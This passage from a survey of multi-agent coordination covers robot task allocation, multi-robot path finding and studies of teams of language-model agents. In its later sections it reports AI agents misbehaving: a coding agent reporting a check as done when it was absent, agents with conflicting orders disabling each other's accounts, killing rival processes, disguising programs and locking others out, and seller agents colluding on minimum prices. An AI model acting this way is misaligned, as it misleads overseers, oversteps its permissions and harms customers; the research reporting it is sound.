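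*Varying Bundle Size Reactive Multi-Task Assignment using Selective Cost Estimation* (2026) returns to a central auctioneer. Each robot works out its own costs, which may take a lot of planning, and a central program then chooses the best set of bundles. The robots still don't have to reveal how they calculated those costs. The paper argues that CBBA requires good communication and cost estimates that take little computation.

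### Paths for thousands of robots

Warehouse robots that have been assigned tasks must still avoid each other. In multi-robot path finding, each robot moves one square at a time on a grid, and two robots are in conflict if they enter the same square at the same moment or try to swap squares. The traffic laws of Shoham and Tennenholtz prevented such conflicts by requiring long detours. Later programs search for shorter routes.

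Guni Sharon, Roni Stern, Ariel Felner and Nathan Sturtevant published conflict-based search, a central method, in 2012. It plans the shortest route for each robot as if that robot were alone. If robots A and B would both enter a square at step 3, it considers two cases, one in which A may not enter that square at step 3 and one in which B may not. It replans only the robot concerned, continues with whichever case has the lowest total travel time so far, and repeats this for the next conflict. The first set of routes it finds without a conflict has the lowest possible total travel time. That set may have both robots give way a little, which RAND's single replanner could not arrange. Each conflict can double the number of cases, so twenty conflicts can produce more than a million.

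Priority inheritance with backtracking (PIBT), which Keisuke Okumura and colleagues published in 2019, plans only each robot's next step and coordinates only neighbouring robots. Each robot's priority rises the longer it has been travelling. Suppose A has the highest priority and wants B's square. B inherits A's priority and has to move, so if B wants C's square, C must move too, even though C had outranked B. Without inheritance, C could stay put and A would be stuck behind B. If C has nowhere to go, B reports this to A, and A tries another square or waits.

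Under PIBT, every robot reaches its destination at some point, as long as every two neighbouring squares lie on a loop, which rules out dead-end corridors. The routes may be far from the shortest, and robots that have arrived may have to move again to let others through. The right of way passes to whichever robot would otherwise be stuck, as in Yokoo's changing order, though PIBT took the idea of priority inheritance from the scheduling of computer processes.

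PIBT is fast enough for very large fleets, and researchers soon built it into central planners. In 2023, Okumura built a central search around it that solved 99% of a standard set of problems, with up to a thousand robots, within ten seconds on a desktop computer. The League of Robot Runners, a competition sponsored by Amazon's robotics division, gave programs one second per step to direct up to 10,000 simulated robots that received new errands as they finished old ones. The 2023 winner used PIBT to make a first plan and spent the rest of each second improving it centrally.

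In 2025, He Jiang and colleagues beat that winner with robots that choose their own moves. Each robot runs the same neural network on its surroundings and on messages from its neighbours, and a version of PIBT settles the remaining conflicts. With up to 10,000 robots, the system completed 16% more errands on average than the best search method in the comparison. But the network had learned by imitating a central planner, and the physical test had only 10 real robots, alongside 100 virtual ones.

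The largest working robot fleet appears to be centrally managed. In July 2025 Amazon announced its millionth robot, spread over more than 300 sites, together with an AI model called DeepFleet, which it likened to a city's traffic management system and expected to shorten travel times by 10%. Each site is a separate problem, so no single planner handles a million robots. But a warehouse owner has good radio coverage, powerful computers and full authority over every robot, so most of the early arguments against central control don't apply. Those arguments are stronger for satellites and for drones that fly out of range of each other.

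### One score and honest agents

Unlike the contract net and partial global planning, these algorithms come with proofs that the agents will finish and, in some cases, of how good the result will be. But most of them assume that all the agents want the same thing. Fioretto and colleagues call full cooperation by far the most common assumption in the optimization work. *ADOPT-ing* notes that the agents maximise their combined satisfaction, rather than the satisfaction of the least satisfied agent or of each agent separately.

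An agent with its own interests could exploit this easily. Suppose the owner of x1 prefers the value 1. If the owner pretends that 1 is the only value x1 can take, x3 changes to 2 at a cost of 3, although the true problem has a solution with zero cost. The other agents cannot detect the lie, because the algorithm protects privacy by never showing them x1's list of values. A robot in a CBBA auction could also win any task it wanted by inflating its bid. Researchers have worked on versions for agents with mixed motives, but Fioretto and colleagues judged the effort modest.

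The agents also cannot argue, because a nogood identifies a combination of values that fails but not why. Agent x1 therefore cannot suggest a way around the difficulty. Agents that designed the turbine blade this way would find the lighter alloy only if a designer had already included it in the list of values.

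## Teams of language-model agents, 2023 to the present

Since 2023, researchers and companies have built teams of agents that run on large language models, mostly to write software, analyse data or search the web. Unlike agents that exchange nogoods, these agents can give their reasons in ordinary English and suggest options that no designer listed. Often every agent in a team runs on the same model, so the agents differ only in their instructions and in what they have seen.

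Designers wire these teams in three main ways:

- In a fixed sequence, each agent passes its work to the next. ChatDev and MetaGPT imitate a software company in this way, with agents in roles such as programmer and tester.
- Under a lead agent, one agent divides the task, hands out the parts and combines the results.
- Among peers, the agents talk to each other directly and none of them directs the rest.

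Strictly speaking, only teams of peers have no hierarchy. *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) places central and peer control at opposite ends of a scale, with many designs in between.

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined more than 1,600 logs from seven popular frameworks that ran models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. They found fourteen types of failure in three groups: poorly specified tasks and roles, misalignment between agents, and missing checks on the result. Misalignment, which includes conflicting objectives and ignored messages, made up about a third of the failures. They concluded that better models would not fix all of these failures, since an organisation of able members can still fail if it is badly structured. We can't tell from the logs whether one agent working alone would have done better.

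### One agent, a leader or peers

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They gave single agents and teams the same tools, instructions and computing budget, and varied only the model and how the agents were connected. They tested 260 combinations of model, agent arrangement and benchmark, using nine models up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table gives the average share of tasks solved on five of the six benchmarks.

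| | Single agent | Lead agent | Peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| Crafting in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

Across these five rows, the lead-agent teams average 47.2%, the peers 48.9% and the single agents 47.7%. In the 1980s, Lesser's group similarly found that neither a hierarchy nor a network of equals was clearly better at tracking vehicles. The type of task mattered far more than how the agents were organized. In financial analysis, one agent could study regulatory news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. To make a wall in Minecraft, an agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone and crafts the wall. A team assigned the recipe to one agent, an inventory check to another and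 the crafting to a third, but only the third agent's work was necessary. Smith and Davis's advice to use the contract net for tasks that divide into fairly independent parts still holds.

Communication made teams use more tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). Teams of peers used 263% more than a single agent, and teams with a lead agent used 285% more. Because the budgets were equal, every message left fewer tokens for the task itself. Extra agents rarely helped once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. In the journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), this threshold correctly predicted, in 94% of the validation cases on two benchmarks, whether a team would help. As models improve, more tasks should cross the threshold. But the study provides little evidence about projects that are too big for one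 agent, and it did not count finishing sooner as a benefit of teams.

A lead agent can also catch mistakes. From the agents' logs, Kim and colleagues estimated that errors multiplied 17.2-fold when agents worked separately and nobody compared their answers, 7.8-fold among peers and 4.4-fold under a lead agent. But teams' task failure rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times those of single agents, and the error factor did not help predict performance once the other measures were in the statistical model.

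Peers did well in a newer experiment, where the work divided easily. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents running Claude Mythos Preview searched fifteen software projects for security flaws, with a shared forum and no assigned areas. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working separately in assigned areas found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the flaws the peers found were outside the areas assigned to the separate agents, and without those the two methods used roughly the same number of tokens per flaw. The peers specialised and built their own tools, and the two methods had only 12 flaws in common. One agent's missed flaw does not harm another agent's search, so these peers had little reason for conflict.

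### Two programmers and one file

Programmers who change the same code get in each other's way. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents cope with this on 652 tasks from real open-source projects. Each task has two features that can coexist but usually require changes to the same lines. Two agents each build one feature, seeing only that feature and working in their own copy of the code, and they can message each other at any time. Afterwards a program merges their changes and runs the tests for both features.

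In January 2026, pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 25% of the tasks, about half the rate of a single agent that built both features. On a subset of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which reduced merge conflicts but did not significantly raise the success rate. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, 29.4% of pairs ended in a merge conflict, compared with 51.5% otherwise. Successful pairs also named more files and line numbers. The agents had agreed on where each would edit but not on what the code should do. In one case, they kept to separate lines but never discussed the values that both pieces of code had to use. This is an indirect conflict, in which neither agent finds anything wrong with its own work.

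Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts closely and put each down to one main cause:

- In 42%, an agent had heard its partner's plan and went ahead as if the partner's code would not exist.
- In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised, or promised something that its partner could not check.
- In 26%, communication itself broke down, for example because an agent never answered a direct question.

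Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports an exchange in which agent A warns agent B that the merge will fail if B adds A's part of a shared section to its own copy. B replies that it will add the complete section, including A's part, and does so.

In another case an agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported it as done, but the check was missing from the merged code. A joint persistent goal requires agents to report to each other, but this does not help if an agent sincerely reports work it has not done. Khatua and colleagues recommended promises that the partner can verify, such as pasting the exact code that both sides will share. Singh's social commitments also rest on the idea that promises should be verifiable.

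The separate copies made the test harder than ordinary programming, where colleagues can usually look at each other's work. Some pairs still succeeded by having both agents confirm a division of roles, by assigning blocks of lines, or by having one agent offer two complete plans and the other pick one, but such exchanges were rare.

### What happened when peers shared one codebase

Companies have tried much larger groups on a shared codebase. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) describes how Cursor, a maker of programming tools, first gave all its agents equal status. Each agent checked a shared file, claimed a task and locked the file while updating it. Agents held locks too long or forgot to release them, and twenty agents got as much done as two or three. Cursor then let agents write without a lock and rejected any write based on an outdated version of the file.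 Agents no longer waited for locks, but they chose small, safe changes and none took on the hard problems.

Smith and Davis had noted that with a common task board, only the agents doing the work choose the tasks. Cursor's remedy was to give that choice to other agents. Planner agents create tasks, worker agents carry them out without consulting each other, and a judge agent decides after each cycle whether to continue. This resembles a contract net without bids. Lin reported that hundreds of workers then wrote over a million lines of a web browser in about a week, with few conflicts. Cursor also removed an agent responsible for resolving conflicts, because it slowed the work and the workers could handle conflicts themselves. GPT-5.2 did best at such long work. Lin published no controlled comparison, so some of the improvement may have come from better instructions, to which he gave much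 of the credit.

Anthropic's experiment with game-building makes the effect of the model clearer. Groups of 10 to 80 agents spent twelve hours building an online fantasy game in one codebase. Anthropic varied the model and told some groups to form teams freely, some to adopt set roles and some to obey one agent as chief executive. The instructions made little difference, and the games were bad under all of them, but the models behaved very differently:

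- With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, 80 agents proposed 876 and 980 changes, and most never got into the shared code. Proposals often clashed, and the agents then abandoned them.
- With Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, most changes got in, because agents kept almost entirely to files of their own.
- With Sonnet 5, agents worked on each other's files and still got most of their changes in.

All five models came out after those tested in CooperBench, so its 25% figure is probably out of date for the strongest agents. The comparison is loose, though, because the game did not test whether merged changes worked together.

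### A generator, a battery and three ways to agree

*Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a measurable conflict between two agents running Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The agents shared control of two diesel generators, three solar plants and two batteries on a simulated power network. The cost agent's goal was to supply power as cheaply as possible, while the resilience agent's goal was to save diesel and keep the batteries full for an emergency.

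They disagreed most sharply at seven in the evening, when grid power was expensive. The cost agent wanted 600 kW from the generators and 337.5 kW from the batteries. The resilience agent wanted no diesel and wanted to charge the batteries at 337.5 kW. Neither revealed the formula behind its wishes. Each had software that computed its own best settings, and a tool for working out a concession of whatever size it chose. They had at most ten rounds, and tried three methods:

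1. In bilateral negotiation, the agents exchanged offers and reasons directly.
2. With a mediator, a third language-model agent collected their proposals, weighed them and suggested compromises.
3. In the fixed procedure, an ordinary program calculated a weighted average of the proposals. The agents moved towards it, and the program calculated a new one. If they had not agreed after ten rounds, the last average became the decision.

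The program gives more weight to an agent that concedes:

weight = (distance of the agent's first proposal from the last average) / (distance of its current proposal from the last average)

To keep the example small, suppose we combine the generators into one total and the batteries into another. The first average is 300 kW of diesel and nothing from the batteries, and each agent is about 452 kW from it. The cost agent halves its diesel but keeps its battery figure, which leaves it 337.5 kW away, with a weight of 452/337.5 = 1.34. The resilience agent stops charging but keeps its diesel figure, which leaves it 300 kW away, with a weight of 1.51. The new average is 1.34 × 300/2.85 = 141 kW of diesel and 1.34 × 337.5/2.85 = 159 kW from the batteries.

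The resilience agent has lost nothing, because total output is still 300 kW and its formula counts a kilowatt from either source the same. The cost agent has gained, because battery power matters more to it than diesel. The average shifted only because the agents conceded on different things. If they had been negotiating over a single quantity, the two weights would have cancelled exactly and the average would have stayed at the midpoint, however much either conceded.

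The agents found this trade under all three methods, ending with little diesel and a modest discharge from the batteries. Over 20 trials, Poudel and colleagues scored the outcomes from 0, the worst an agent could get, to 1, the best.

| | Cost agent | Resilience agent |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral negotiation | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Mediator | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Fixed procedure | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Midpoint of the first proposals | 0.50 | 0.50 |

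Both agents did better under bilateral negotiation than under the fixed procedure, and negotiation reached outcomes that could not improve for one agent without getting worse for the other. But its results varied a lot from trial to trial and often favoured one side. More structure made the results steadier and more even, but lost some value. These differences don't show in the averages, where the gap between the two agents is 0.07 under both bilateral negotiation and the fixed procedure.

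Poudel and colleagues described one trial of each method in detail. The negotiating agents agreed in 5 rounds and the mediated agents in 9. Under the fixed procedure, the agents had not agreed after 10 rounds, because the resilience agent had reduced its concessions almost to nothing and would not switch from charging the batteries to discharging them.

GTE's engineers faced a similar choice in 1989, when their agents arbitrated in heavy traffic and could negotiate in light traffic. Their rule depended on a third party being quick, but Poudel's third parties were slow because they went back to the agents every round. An arbitrator that imposed the midpoint would finish after one exchange, but both agents would do noticeably worse. On these figures, an operator with a minute to spare should probably let the agents talk, and one with a second should impose a settlement. An operator who cares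 most about predictable results has a reason to prefer the fixed procedure even when there is time. Predictability was not a factor in the GTE rule. Poudel and colleagues did not vary the time pressure, and all 20 trials replayed the same hour with the same model, so the results show how much the model's behaviour varies but are little guide to other conflicts.

### Contradictory orders

The power agents knew that they were negotiating, but Anthropic also tested agents that did not know about each other. Three copies of a model, working on one shared machine, each had orders to rewrite the same program in a different language. Their goals conflicted, so no schedule could satisfy all three.

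Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model with agents that had conflicting orders. Whichever model they ran, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that kept killing rival processes and disguised their own programs as someone else's. In most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either one agent locked the others out or the conflict never ended. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. In many of the successful episodes, the agents worked out that their orders conflicted, cleaned up the damage and asked a person to decide.

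This is a sensible outcome, since only the people who gave the orders could say which one they meant. But agents running the Mythos models often locked the other agents out before making peace with them. In a hospital or a power station, the lockout might do damage before then.

Copies of one model also tend to make the same choice at the same moment. In one run, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate code branches the same name. When agents had to share a system of limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with requests. In one run, the system accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests. A fixed order among the agents, such as the alphabetical one in asynchronous backtracking, would break such ties with little overhead. Greater ability may not help. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, found that sophisticated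 agents did worse than simple ones when a shared resource was scarce, and better when it was plentiful.

Language models bargained poorly against specialised programs in the simulated freight market, but they readily agree with each other when agreement is profitable. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product, each told to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round, while those without one matched each other's public prices to the penny. For the agents, this is successful cooperation without a superior, but it comes at customers' expense.

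Conflicts over beliefs also remain hard. In another of Anthropic's tests, four agents had to choose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, while facts known to only one agent favoured the better one. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running other models 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Agents in the groups tended to leave out their private facts, or to drop them once the others agreed. Lesser's two aircraft trackers had avoided this failure because A revised its interpretation when B's track explained more of the evidence.

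### What the Agent2Agent protocol leaves open

The Agent2Agent protocol gives agents from different companies a common format for messages. Google later gave it to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects. Version 1.0, which Microsoft (2026) called the first stable release, is now in use. The protocol defines four things, according to the Agentic AI Foundation:

- An agent card says who an agent is, what it can do and how to reach it.
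- A task is a unit of work with an identifier and a status.
- A message carries text, files or structured data.
- An artifact is what the task produces.

The protocol assumes that an agent cannot see the other agent's plans, tools or memory. This suits agents with separate owners, but it rules out methods such as partial global planning unless the agents choose to send their plans.

Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists negotiation among its goals, but uses the word for agreement on whether to exchange text, files or structured data. It has no procedure for resolving conflicts. If two companies' agents both ask a haulage firm's agent for its last truck on Friday, the firm's agent can accept one task and reject the other, or ask whether Saturday would do. The agents can bargain in their messages in any words they like, but the protocol doesn't determine who has priority,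 how many offers they may exchange or what happens to a firm that accepts both tasks.

In Agent2Agent, the requesting agent reads the other agents' cards, picks one agent and sends it the task. A group that wants competing bids has to add its own convention for them. FIPA's earlier contract net standard had separate message types that let any agent tell an offer from a question.

### Are researchers ignoring the older literature?

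La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, argued that work on language-model teams borrows the vocabulary of multi-agent systems without the substance, and risks solving again what the older field has solved. One of them is Michael Wooldridge, who has worked on multi-agent systems for over thirty years. They made four main complaints:

- Developers train language models to answer users, one at a time, and not to deal with other agents.
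- Designers build the environment around language models, which makes it hard for any other kind of agent to join.
- Agents take turns or run in parallel without interacting, whereas real agents act at any moment. In a collection of more than 1,400 papers, La Malfa and colleagues found 22 that dealt explicitly with agents acting out of step.
- Agents talk in free text, which is costly and ambiguous, although structured languages such as FIPA's exist. Researchers also rarely measure the group behaviour they report.

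Their examples include CAMEL, a 2023 system in which two agents converse to complete a task. The agents sometimes swapped roles by accident or got stuck in endless exchanges. Zlotkin and Rosenschein's postmen could not get stuck this way, because their protocol ends after any round without a concession. The power-grid study supports the complaint, because it compares negotiation, mediation and a fixed procedure, much as DAI researchers did, but cites nothing published before 2004.

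La Malfa and colleagues also presented the counterarguments that a lead agent or fixed workflow may be enough for most practical jobs, that better memory and fewer errors may remove the weaknesses of free text, and that natural language may be good enough for large groups. Kim and colleagues added that older mechanisms often assume structured messages, which limits how directly they apply to agents that communicate in natural language. Lin reported that Cursor had tried models from distributed computing and organisational design, and that not all of them worked for agents.

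The strongest version of the reply is that capable models need fewer protocols, and the date of each result matters. Sonnet 5 agents merged shared work that Sonnet 4.6 agents could not, and Mythos 5 agents reached a truce without a rule telling them to. However, *Single-agent Scaling Fails Multi-agent Intelligence* (2025) tested 41 models and found that greater ability in one agent does not reliably bring ability in a group. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that models that do well alone can do badly when they collaborate. Both papers tested models older than Mythos 5, but groups of Mythos 5 agents still chose wrongly about 15% of the time on problems that one fully informed agent almost always solved.

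Better models also leave the problem of incentives unsolved. Better reasoning helps an agent exaggerate its own needs as much as it helps it find out what a partner needs, so the old questions about lying and binding commitments return when agents have different owners. The charge that this research ignores earlier work is becoming less fair. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) discusses the earlier literature on coordination, and Wooldridge (2026), in *Rethinking Multi-agent Systems in the Era of LLMs*, told the field's main conference that language models had revived its old dream. He said that Google DeepMind's co-Scientist, a team of agents that helps with research, was organised exactly as researchers had envisaged decades ago.
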